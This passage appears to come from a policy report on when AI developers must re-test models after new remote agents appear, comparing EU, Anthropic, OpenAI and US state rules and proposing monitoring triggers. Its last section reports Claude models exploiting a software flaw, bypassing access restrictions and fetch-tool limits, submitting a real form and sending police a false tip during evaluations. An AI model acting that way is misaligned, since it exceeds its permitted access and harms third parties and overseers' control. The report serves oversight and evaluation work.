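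The schedule can also cause a long delay before a public analysis accounts for a new agent. Suppose one report has a coverage date of 1 January and is published on 31 January, and the next is published six months later, on 31 July. If a new agent becomes available on 2 January, the public may wait almost seven months for an analysis that takes it into account. With reports every three months, the longest wait would be about four months.

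Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. A new outside agent does not trigger this requirement, because Anthropic has not released a new model. The second is when Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish. Because this second requirement depends on a judgement about risk, a new agent could in principle trigger it by making an internal model more dangerous. The second requirement does not cover chemical or biological weapons, or models that only the public uses.

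Outsiders have few ways to find an omission. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but point out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information important for judging the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. A reviewer considers whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, and could ask which remote agents the evaluators took into account.

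Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations. The company's voluntary policy may therefore omit re-testing that the EU Code would require.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI divides its rules between two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets California's law and the EU Code. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. However, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's 1 September announcement about its Astra model, still relied on the 2025 version.

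OpenAI's 2025 policy applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a danger threshold without suitable safeguards already in place. One example is a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. A new remote agent could have that effect. But the changes OpenAI mentions, such as releasing the weights or adding major features, are all its own decisions, and an outsider who lists an agent has not updated an OpenAI deployment. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the policy applies.

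OpenAI's approach to elicitation offers a better basis for a new test. The company treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It commits to watching for changes in elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed". Showing a model how to hire a specialist is arguably an elicitation technique, and a new specialist makes it more effective. But the policy sets no deadline and lets OpenAI decide when reassessment is needed.

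The policy's danger thresholds take more account of outside help than its rule about when to test does. A "tool-augmented model" can reach the critical level in cybersecurity. In biology, a model can reach that level if it can be connected to tools and equipment and then complete the whole process of making certain biological threats without human intervention. An automated laboratory that began taking orders from AI agents might bring an unchanged model up to this threshold, but the policy would not clearly require OpenAI to test the model again. OpenAI's September finding that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity also concerned what the model could do "with the right tools and access".

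OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a system there with dangerous capabilities and weaker protections. It must first confirm the situation rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. This provision concerns a rival system that is dangerous by itself. An outside agent that only supplies a missing step to OpenAI's model would be a reason for stronger safeguards, so OpenAI would need to establish which case it faced before changing anything.

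OpenAI's newer framework, from 2026, follows the EU Code but is narrower in places. OpenAI commits to updating its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, the same test the Code uses. Its examples are further training, riskier integration into OpenAI's own systems, and serious incidents. It omits the Code's examples of additional tools and lost external validity, but these could still count because OpenAI presents its list only as examples.

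The difference is larger in the six-monthly rule. The code requires an updated report unless an exemption applies, but OpenAI commits only to "determine whether to update" its report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's "capabilities have not materially changed". This adds a materiality test and omits propensities and affordances. OpenAI could therefore decide against an update for an unchanged model without determining whether a new agent alters its affordances. The published framework is only a summary of the one OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the full version may follow the code more closely.

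OpenAI also says it may run light tests when it has "reason to believe a model's risk profile may have materially changed". The release of a capable new agent would be such a reason. But OpenAI says only that it "may" run these tests "from time to time", so the framework allows a prompt response to a new agent but does not require one.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Listing a new outside agent in a third party's directory does not modify the developer's model, so it does not require another report. OpenAI seems to read the law this way. It uses one document as both its EU Model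 Report and its California transparency report, but commits to updating that document after release only for models subject to the EU's AI Act.

The law's recurring duties are also a poor substitute for re-testing. In the yearly review of its framework, a developer can confirm that its procedures are adequate without running a model. SB 53 also requires reports, which Williams and Freund describe as quarterly, summarising the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These reports would not necessarily cover a customer's system that hires agents from a public directory.

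Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. This duty could apply if a system caused serious harm with the help of a new remote agent, and the investigation might show that the old evaluation was out of date. This discovery would come too late, because evaluations are meant to get safeguards in place before harm occurs.

SB 53 could still make a re-testing rule binding, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework commits it to a new test whenever a reachable agent can do a limiting step half the time, California could enforce that commitment even though the law did not require the company to make it. The exact wording of a framework therefore matters legally, which may discourage developers from writing precise triggers that they could later fail to act on.

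New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York would learn of a failure sooner than California would, because its deadline is shorter. But the report would still come after the new agent had contributed to a dangerous event.

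Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits would give someone outside the company a regular chance to check whether old test results still hold. Auditors who check only whether the developer followed its own framework could approve an outdated evaluation that the framework allowed, but if they also examine the evidence about capabilities, they could check which agents have become available since each test.

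### The rules compared

The table shows how each rule applies to an unchanged model that gains access to a capable new remote agent through a directory it could already search.

| Instrument | Trigger | Does the new agent count? | Who must notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, light tests (Measure 1.2) | Points chosen by the developer | If the developer defines a trigger that covers it | The developer |
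| EU Code, report update (Measure 7.6) | Loss of the justification for accepting the risk | Yes, if it materially undermines the justification | The developer, through its own monitoring |
| EU Code, six-monthly update (Measure 7.6) | Calendar, for the most capable models | Disputed: it depends on the meaning of "affordances" | The developer |
| Anthropic's policy of March 2025 (replaced) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | Not by itself, but the six-month trigger would lead to a new test | Anthropic's evaluators |
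| Anthropic's policy of July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | It belongs in the next report if material, but a new test is optional | Anthropic, and any external reviewer |
| OpenAI's policy of 2025 | A new or updated deployment, or better elicitation techniques | Possibly, at OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI's staff and Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI's legal framework of 2026 | Loss of the justification, with a check every six months | Yes, if it materially undermines the justification, though the six-monthly check looks only at capabilities | OpenAI |
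| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model, the calendar, or an incident | Only if the developer's own framework covers it, or after an incident | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | An incident, alongside a published framework | Probably only after an incident, unless the framework covers it | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual audit from 2028 | Possibly, depending on what the audit examines | The developer and its auditor |

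## Setting triggers that respond to new remote agents

A re-evaluation trigger is a preset condition that requires evaluators to retest a system. Most existing triggers depend on something the developer does, such as training a stronger model, so someone else's new agent doesn't activate them. The most useful trigger for new outside agents is the arrival of one advertised as able to do a step the system usually fails. Evaluators can search for such agents every week and check the claims with little effort. They can also regularly run a probe set, a small group of test tasks, to catch gains that the searches miss. Elapsed time and incidents are worth keeping as backup triggers, but growth in the number of listed agents provides almost no information about a particular system.

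### Five signals compared

| Signal | What it detects | Delay | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (six months) | Any change that a full evaluation can find | Three months on average, six at most | A full evaluation each time | Leaves long gaps, and repeats tests when nothing relevant has changed |
| Growth in directory listings | More entries | Days | Almost nothing | Counts dead, duplicate and irrelevant entries, and hardly moves when one important agent arrives |
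| A new agent that claims to do a limiting step | A possible cause of a jump, perhaps before the system uses it | About a week, with weekly searches | Searches and short trials | Operators make false claims, and searches miss private agents and unannounced upgrades |
| A rise on a probe set | A gain by the whole system, whatever the cause | A week for a large gain, about a month for a small one | 30 task attempts a week | Chance or a change in grading can raise the score, and the system may not find the new agent |
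| An incident | Harm or a near miss in real use | No upper limit | Little to run, but the harm may be severe | It comes too late, and a quiet period proves little |

Gaps between scheduled tests matter even when tests are frequent. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied companies that host the same open models at different prices and quality levels. They replayed recorded results through software that chose a provider for each query. When the software tested every provider once per 100 rounds, it sent 3.7% of queries to providers below the required quality. With one test per 1,600 rounds, that share was 38.6%. Software that checked providers continuously while using them kept that share below 1% and spent much less on dedicated tests.

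That experiment tested for drops in quality, and its software learned from the queries it was already serving. An evaluator watching for a dangerous capability rarely gets such feedback from ordinary use and must run probes to get it. In both cases, though, a change that happens between tests goes undetected until the next one.

### Why listing counts mislead

A trigger based on growth in the number of available tools would fire whether or not the new tools could help the system. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers in the Model Context Protocol registry on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, a rise of 46% in 39 days. At that pace, a trigger set at 20% growth would have fired after about 17 days.

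Many of the entries don't work. Afsar randomly sampled 400 servers that users install on their own computers and tried to start each one once. Only 48.8% completed the first exchange of messages, while 13.3% needed login details and 37.5% failed to start properly. Servers that run on their publishers' machines may be no better. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), only 76 of the 179 tested were reachable. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 servers that had answered one scan were unreachable about three days later, so a count of reachable servers can change for reasons unrelated to new skills.

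The total also depends on which directories an evaluator searches. *Ads for Agents* (2026) identified 155 candidate directories of these servers, of which 41 met its conditions, such as listing at least 100 servers and allowing automated collection. An evaluator who adds a directory will see a jump in listings even if no new servers have appeared.

Counts of agents can also mislead because one operator can register many. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them. Registrations are also a poor measure of use. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 386,665 agent identities registered on blockchains. One network held 61.6% of the identities but only 2.2% of the feedback records, while another held 10.5% of the identities and 79.5% of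 the feedback.

These are mostly counts of tools and registrations. A clean count of working remote agents would be better, but still a poor trigger. Adding a thousand agents for travel would not help a system that fails at chemistry, and adding one agent that could help would raise a total of 24,135 by only 0.004%.

### Watching the steps that hold the system back

With a list of limiting steps, the evaluator can pick out the few new agents worth examining. In the three-step example, even perfect help with the first two steps would raise the overall success rate only from 16% to 20%. The evaluator can therefore ignore any new agent that offers only those steps and examine agents that might do the third.

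Rerunning the inventory's saved searches every week will turn up listings that match the third step. Descriptions predicted performance badly in *AgentSearchBench*, so a match should at first lead only to a short trial. Suppose the evaluators give each matching agent ten examples of the third step and test it further if it gets at least four right. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would pass this trial 99.9% of the time, and one that succeeds half the time would pass 83% of the time. An agent no better than the system itself, at 20%, would pass 12% of the time. The low pass mark is sensible because it reduces the risk of missing a capable agent, and wrongly passing a weak one leads only to a longer trial.

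Unannounced upgrades need a different check, because the listing stays the same. Researchers have developed cheap ways to detect when a company changes the model behind its service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words and can detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, supplied those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly divided between answers, because a tiny change in the model can noticeably change how often it gives each one. The method cost one-thirtieth as much as the next cheapest output-only method.

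Both methods were designed for models, and a remote agent that searches the web or consults a database may answer differently from day to day even without an upgrade. The methods also detect only that an agent has changed, not whether it has improved. Evaluators could use the second method to decide which familiar agents to try again first.

The list of steps also misses new agents that help in unforeseen ways, such as by avoiding the third step. Evaluators can add searches for the whole task, but they also need a signal that doesn't depend on guessing how the task will be done.

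### A weekly probe of 30 tasks

A probe set provides that signal because it measures the whole system. Suppose the evaluators choose 30 tasks at random from January's 200 and run the system on them once a week, with the same budget and freedom to hire agents. If nothing has changed, the system should complete about five. The evaluators set an alarm to go off if it completes 10 or more.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm in one run is

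P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(30, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 30,

where X is the number of successes and C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 30. At the baseline of 16% this comes to 1.50%. Over 52 runs, that is 0.78 false alarms a year, or one every 67 weeks on average.

If the success rate rises to 60%, as it would with the strong third-step agent, a single run triggers the alarm 99.9% of the time. If it rises only to 26%, each run triggers the alarm 23% of the time, so the evaluators take about four weeks on average to detect the change. This delay is tolerable here because a system at 26% is still 24 points below the danger threshold. Missing a 10-point rise would be much more serious for a system that started at 40%, because the rise would bring it to the threshold.

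The evaluators can change the balance by moving the alarm level or by combining results from several weeks. The table shows both, with the four-week rules applied to separate blocks of 120 attempts.

| Alarm rule | False alarms per year | Chance that one reading detects a rise to 26% | Chance that one reading detects a rise to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more of 30, weekly | 4.9 | 54% | Over 99.9% |
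| 10 or more of 30, weekly | 0.78 | 23% | 99.9% |
| 12 or more of 30, weekly | 0.07 | 7% | 99% |
| 26 or more of 120, every four weeks | 0.81 | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 28 or more of 120, every four weeks | 0.30 | 78% | Over 99.9% |

Lowering the weekly alarm from 10 to 8 makes a small rise easier to catch but adds about four false alarms a year. Pooling is more efficient. Four separate weekly runs with the alarm at 10 would have a 66% chance of catching a rise to 26% at least once, while the pooled rule has an 88% chance with almost the same number of false alarms. However, the pooled rule may not catch a large jump until the end of the block. The evaluators can avoid this by using the pooled rule at 26 together with the weekly rule at 12, which would give fewer than one false alarm a year in total.

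These figures depend heavily on the baseline. If the true rate was 20% all along, which January's margin of error allows, the weekly alarm at 10 would go off about 3.2 times a year even if the environment never changed. Evaluators should therefore run the probe set itself several times before deployment to learn its normal score. They also need a stable grader, because a language model that marks the answers may become more lenient after an update. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes checking for this with a fixed set of reference items.

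The attempts aren't fully independent either. If a popular remote agent goes offline on the day of the run, many tasks may fail together. Remote agents also see parts of the tasks, so their operators may store those parts and later return prepared answers. Keeping a reserve of unseen tasks helps evaluators check a suspicious rise in scores.

A weekly probe is cheaper than a full evaluation, but at a limit of $20 per task, 30 tasks cost up to $600 a week, or about $31,000 a year. The 1,560 attempts a year are nearly eight times the number in January's evaluation. The probe mainly saves staff time, because software can run and mark it, while a full evaluation needs people to improve the prompts, build simulated partners and read transcripts. A developer with many systems might run the probes monthly and rely more on the searches.

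### Carrying evidence forward

Pooling requires the evaluators to choose a period in advance, and the success rate may start to rise in the middle of it. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by keeping a running total of evidence that the rate has gone up. Hospitals use such charts to monitor surgeons. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a version for yes-or-no outcomes that compares a normal rate θ₀ with a changed rate θ₁. Each success adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) to the total, and each failure adds ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative when the changed rate is higher. The total never falls below zero, so a long period with few successes cannot hide a later rise.

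With rates of 16% and 26%, each success adds 0.49 to the total and each failure subtracts 0.13, so the total grows in any week with more than 6.2 successes out of 30. A rule of thumb in *Statistical Process Control*, the lecture notes of Bourazas (2026), gives a similar threshold of 6.3, halfway between the normal level and the level one wants to detect.

The evaluators can simplify this to a rule they could apply on paper. Each week, they subtract 6 from the number of successes and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero if it turns negative. They raise the alarm when the total reaches 6. Starting from zero, weekly results of 8, 9 and 7 bring the total to 2, then 5, then 6, so the alarm goes off in the third week even though no single week had 10 or more successes.

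This rule gives a false alarm once every 105 weeks on average, compared with every 67 weeks for the simple weekly alarm, and it detects a rise to 26% after an average of 3.9 weeks, compared with 4.3. It still detects a rise to 60% in the first run 99% of the time.

The advantage can be much larger in other settings. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated charts for spotting doctors who order unnecessary bone scans. A chart that judged each period separately took an average of 23.0 quarters to detect a change. A CUSUM took 6.7, and a moving average weighted toward recent results took 5.5.

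Newer methods aim to limit false alarms however long the monitoring lasts. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats each result as a bet against the claim that risk is still acceptable, and raises an alarm when the winnings grow too large. Ordinary significance tests lack this protection when people repeat them every week. In *Who Drifted*, a common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another, compared with 3% for a method designed for repeated testing. For 30 tasks a week, a CUSUM is probably enough, and it is easier to explain to the managers who must act on its alarms.

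### From a cheap watch to a full evaluation

The signals work best in stages, with evaluators using quick checks to decide when to run more demanding ones. They watch for new agents through the weekly searches and the ten-task trials. When an agent passes its trial, the evaluators give it a longer one and run the probe set after telling the system where to find the agent. They supply the address because the system might otherwise take months to discover the agent, while a determined user could provide it on the first day.

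A full evaluation follows if the probe raises an alarm or the longer trial meets an expiry condition in the January report, such as an agent completing the third step half the time. A serious incident or the passing of the expiry date leads straight to a full evaluation. Routine probes continue even in weeks when the searches find nothing. He and colleagues found a similar division useful for model providers, with testing before first use catching providers that were poor from the start and continued monitoring catching those that changed later.

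Setting the alarm levels requires a judgement about harm and cost. Evaluators can calculate how often each rule would give a false alarm or miss a rise, but they can't calculate how many missed rises to accept. Srivastava and Sah separate the people who produce evidence from those who verify it and those who set the thresholds for decisions, much as companies separate bookkeeping from auditing. Under that arrangement, the evaluators would propose the alarm levels, a second team would check the calculations, and a safety committee or the board would approve the levels. The product team should not have the final say, because it would bear the cost of a delay.

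Srivastava and Sah also require decision thresholds to be set beforehand. Otherwise, a manager with a release a week away might dismiss 10 successes on the probe as luck and move the alarm to 12, which would cut the chance of catching a small rise from 23% to 7%. A nervous evaluator might instead treat 9 successes as an alarm after seeing them, which would raise the false-alarm rate from 0.78 to 2.1 a year. The committee can still revise a threshold that works badly, but the new level should apply only to later runs, and the reason should be recorded.

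### Safety cases that change during use

A safety case is a natural place to keep these triggers. Researchers have known for some time that safety cases need maintenance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed as a subject for research when and how developers should update them after deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment work for leaving out maintenance over a system's life. It also recalls an older complaint from safety engineering about "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody uses once they are finished.

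*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) offers a template for keeping a safety case current. Each claim has safety performance indicators, measurements that must stay within limits set in advance. The top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. For a system that can hire other agents, an evaluator would have to reword this to say that the system remains acceptably safe as of a particular date, because the important change may come without an update. The probe score and the best third-step success rate among reachable agents could serve as indicators.

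Other proposals would let more outside events trigger reassessment. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes to the system, and when someone identifies a possible risk that nobody anticipated. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that a safety case may need revision because parts of a harmful plan that don't involve the AI have become easier. A new remote agent can likewise make it easier to complete a step that the evaluated system could not do.

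*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines a safety case that lacked measurable conditions for re-evaluation. Google DeepMind's case was meant to cover immediate successors of the tested model for four months, but the reviewers objected that this limit was informal. They recommend listing re-evaluation triggers and collecting data from operation. Their example triggers include capability jumps found by continuous evaluation and new information about threats. A probe alarm and a successful trial of a new agent would fit these descriptions. None of these works tests a trigger for new remote agents, so the alarm levels here are based on arithmetic rather than experience.

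### Would this mean testing all the time?

One objection to alarms is that they will never stop if new agents appear every day, because the environment will always be changing. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) provides evidence for this worry. It applied alarms with formal guarantees to real streams of forecasts, and one family of detectors went off in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The guarantees depended on assumptions that the real data violated. The study concludes that such alarms still need a response policy whose downside stays limited when they are wrong.

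Part of the answer is to look only for changes that bring the system closer to danger. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to methods that detect only harmful shifts, so that harmless ones don't lead to unnecessary intervention. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild shifts in a system's inputs before testing whether an alarm is warranted. The list of limiting steps is a simpler way to filter out harmless changes, because most new agents never match a search and most that match fail the trial.

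The stages also limit unnecessary full evaluations. Suppose the searches find two plausible newcomers a week, none of them better than the system at the third step. About 13 of the 104 found each year would pass the ten-task trial by luck. If each led to one extra probe run with the alarm at 10, those runs would cause about 0.2 unnecessary full evaluations a year, and the weekly CUSUM would add about 0.5. The developer would therefore run an unnecessary full evaluation roughly every 17 months, but would have a good chance of catching a dangerous newcomer within weeks.

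When a full evaluation confirms a real gain that stays below the danger threshold, such as a rise from 16% to 26%, the evaluators should set a new baseline, draw up a new list of limiting steps and recalculate the alarm levels. Otherwise the same alarm will sound every week. The danger threshold must stay at 50%. If it rose with the baseline, a series of small rises, each acceptable compared with the last, could carry the system past 50%.

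If capable specialist agents appear every week, even a well-designed trigger may require full evaluations faster than staff can finish them. The developer could then limit the system to a fixed list of approved agents or adopt the safeguards meant for a system above the threshold. With those safeguards in place, another strong new agent would no longer require an urgent decision about the threshold.

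## Testing again and finding the cause of a change

Suppose the weekly probe raises an alarm in April, and a full evaluation then shows that the system completes 26% of the tasks, up from 16% in January. The system is still below the 50% threshold, but the evaluators can't tell from the score alone why it rose. The cause could be a new remote agent, better prompting, a more lenient grader or leaked test answers. The evaluators can separate these causes by running the same frozen system without remote agents, with January's agents and with today's. Testing with today's agents is hardest because the system has to act on the real internet. Anthropic stopped allowing this in its internal evaluations in October 2026, after its models took unintended actions on real websites.

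### Three runs of the same system

The evaluators first check that they still have January's system, with the same weights, scaffold, instructions, settings and budget, and the same 200 tasks. A developer can keep copies of all of these, but an outside evaluator usually depends on the developer to keep offering the model. Kim and colleagues lost access to one model before they finished their experiments. The evaluators should also grade January's saved answers again. If today's grader accepts 40 of them instead of 32, the change in grader accounts for 4 of the 10 points.

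They then run the tasks in three conditions.

| Condition | Remote agents | Tools and web access |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation off | None | Current |
| January environment | January's, restored or simulated | January's, as far as possible |
| Current environment | Any the system can reach now | Current |

The model, scaffold and budget are the same in the January and current environments, so the difference in performance between them is the environmental gain. The difference between performance with delegation off and performance in the current environment is the total contribution of today's remote agents, including those that already existed in January. If the evaluators also ran the system with delegation off in January, they can repeat that run to check whether something unrelated to remote agents has changed, such as the quality of the search tool.

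Different causes should produce different patterns of scores.

| Delegation off | January environment | Current environment | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16% | 26% | New or improved remote agents, or agents whose operators have stored test answers |
| 26% | 16% | 26% | Better tools, or test answers that have appeared on the web |
| 16% | 26% | 26% | Better instructions for delegating, which help the system use agents that already existed in January |
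| 26% | 26% | 26% | Better prompting in general, a more lenient grader, or an unnoticed change to the model |

Real results will often mix these patterns. If both the tools and the agents have improved, the evaluators can add a run with today's tools and January's agents to see how much each contributes to the change.

If nobody saved enough in January to restore the old environment, the evaluators can compare results with delegation off to results in the current environment. The difference is a rough upper limit on what new agents have added, because January's agents may already have been supplying some of that help. In the three-step example, the limit would be close to the true gain, since no agent available in January could do the third step.

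### When better elicitation looks like a new agent

Evaluators learn how to get more out of a system, so they will probably have better instructions in April than in January. If they change the instructions and the environment together, they can't tell which one raised the score. They can avoid this by testing both sets of instructions in both environments, as in this invented example.

| | January environment | Current environment |
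|---|---|---|
| January's instructions | 16% | 20% |
| Improved instructions | 22% | 35% |

The score rose 19 points, from 16% to 35%. The new agents add 4 points with January's instructions and 13 with the improved ones. The improved instructions add 6 points in the January environment. The remaining 9 points (19 − 4 − 6) appear only when the system has both, because a better specialist is of little use to a system that sends it unclear requests. Someone who compared only the 16% with the 35% would wrongly credit the new agents with all 19 points.

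The 22% means that the system could already do more in January than the evaluators found, so part of the apparent growth is a correction of that earlier mistake. Evaluators who underestimated the system in January need to work harder on elicitation and leave a larger margin for what it misses, whereas new agents are a reason to search the directories more often. The decision about safeguards should be based on the 35%, whatever produced it.

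### Leaked answers

A frozen model can look up test answers that leak after its training, even though it can't have memorised them. Somebody may post the tasks and solutions on a website that the system can search, or the operator of a remote agent may have stored answers to tasks from earlier probe runs. The system's score in the current environment then rises, as it would if a capable new agent had become available, but the system is no better at tasks nobody has seen.

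New tasks are the best check for leaked answers. Suppose the evaluators write 100 in April, following the method they used for the original 200, and the system completes 26% of the old tasks but only 16% of the new ones. The standard error of that difference is about 4.8 points, so the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The new tasks might also be harder. To test this, the evaluators can run both sets with delegation and web search switched off, where leaked answers can't help. If the scores then match, a leak is the more likely explanation.

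A method from Anthropic's September 2026 investigation of several cybersecurity incidents could help with individual tasks. The researchers restarted a model partway through a recorded run, altered what it had seen, and checked whether it acted differently. An evaluator could restart a successful April run just before the remote agent's reply arrives and substitute the reply that January's agent gave. If the system succeeds in nine of ten restarts with the new reply and in two of ten with the old one, the new reply caused the improvement. The evaluator can then send the remote agent the same task with some details changed, to see whether it adapts, as a skilled agent should, or returns a stored answer that fits only the original task.

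### How many tasks the comparison needs

A difference between two scores has a larger margin of error than either score has separately. With 200 separate tasks in each condition, the standard error of a rise from 16% to 26% is

√(0.16 × 0.84 / 200 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 200) = 0.040,

or 4 points. The 10-point rise is therefore about 2.5 standard errors. If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, a little over 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the evaluators can be fairly confident that the score rose but much less sure by how much.

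They were also a little lucky to find it, because a comparison of this size has only about a 70% chance of reaching the usual standard of 1.96 standard errors when the true rise is 10 points. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 260 tasks per condition. Detecting a 5-point rise with the same 80% chance would take about 940, but fewer than 20 would be enough for the jump from 16% to 60%. A modest test is therefore enough for evaluators who care mainly about large jumps, but those whose system is already close to the threshold need a much larger one because a small gain could change the decision.

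### Pairing the results task by task

If both conditions use the same 200 tasks, the evaluators can compare the results for each task and get more from the same number of attempts. Tasks that the system completes in both conditions, or fails in both, say nothing about the direction of a change. The useful ones are the b tasks it completes only in the current environment and the c tasks it completes only in the January environment. The gain is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of tasks, and its standard error is

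√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the system solves 26 tasks it previously failed and fails 6 it previously solved. The total still rises from 32 to 52, as before, but the standard error is now √(32 − 2)/200 = 0.027, so the 10-point rise is about 3.7 standard errors instead of 2.5. Without pairing, the evaluators would have needed about 440 tasks in each condition for the same precision.

Pairing helps more when the tasks differ more in difficulty. If some are easy and some nearly impossible, the system tends to get the same result on a task in both conditions, so few tasks switch by chance. In the three-step example, every task has the same 16% chance of success, so pairing would add no precision. Real tasks vary in difficulty, but with one attempt per task, the result still depends a lot on luck. Several attempts at each task reduce that luck.

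Pairing also gives the evaluators a short list of transcripts to read. If 22 of the 26 newly completed tasks involved the same remote agent, that agent is a likely cause of the change. If only three involved any remote agent, the evaluators should look for another cause. The transcripts of the six newly failed tasks are also worth reading, because they may show the system handing work to an agent that did it badly.

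### Live agents or recordings

Evaluators have to reconstruct the January environment, but for the current one they can use either live agents or recordings. Live agents give the system the same conditions a user's copy would find today, including outages, price rises and vague replies. However, they may change during the test. If an operator upgraded an agent on the third day, the results from before and after the upgrade would describe different environments.

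Outages also reduce how much a test can show, because tasks that fail together count as less evidence than the same number of independent failures. When evaluators run m tasks a day and the results from one day have a correlation of ρ, n tasks are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even with a correlation of only 0.05, 200 tasks run at 40 a day are worth about 68. Running 10 a day for 20 days raises that to about 138, but it also gives the agents four times as long to change. A sensible compromise is to test over a week or two, save every agent's card at the start and end, and repeat a few early tasks on the last day.

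Recordings of an agent's replies don't change, so other evaluators can repeat the test and get comparable results. But a system rarely words a request the same way twice, and a recording contains replies only to requests that someone has already sent. When a new request is close enough to an old one, the evaluators can return the saved reply. For other requests, they can have a language model imitate the agent from its saved work, although the imitation may be better or worse than the original. Sometimes the operator still offers the old version of the agent, and the evaluators can use that instead.

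Evaluators can measure the error from recording only while the original agents are still available. In January, they should run the tasks with both the live agents and the recordings. If the score is 16% with the live agents and 12% with the recordings, using recordings lowers the score by 4 points. An evaluator in April who didn't know this would attribute those 4 points to new agents.

A fixed list of partners, as in *DecisionBench*, or replayed results, as in He and colleagues' experiment, would suit the January environment, but neither can show what a new agent adds. Live tests can, but they need different grading when the correct answer changes, as with prices or news. One solution is to run a trusted reference method at the same time as the system and compare their answers.

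An operator may also treat testers differently from customers. Reid and colleagues point out that one good answer can prove that an agent has a skill, but if its operator had a reason to hide the skill, proving that the agent lacks it would take exhaustive testing. Evaluators can make hiding skills harder by hiring agents through ordinary customer accounts. A poor trial result still doesn't rule out a strong agent, which is another reason to run the whole system in the current environment instead of relying on trials of its possible partners.

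### Anthropic's incidents and the problem of live testing

Running a system in the real environment can affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

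In one incident on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model did this without a harmful request, by filling in a real form on a page its assignment had led it to.

Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Сизов (2026) reported in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, that the suspension covers all internal evaluations and will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents.

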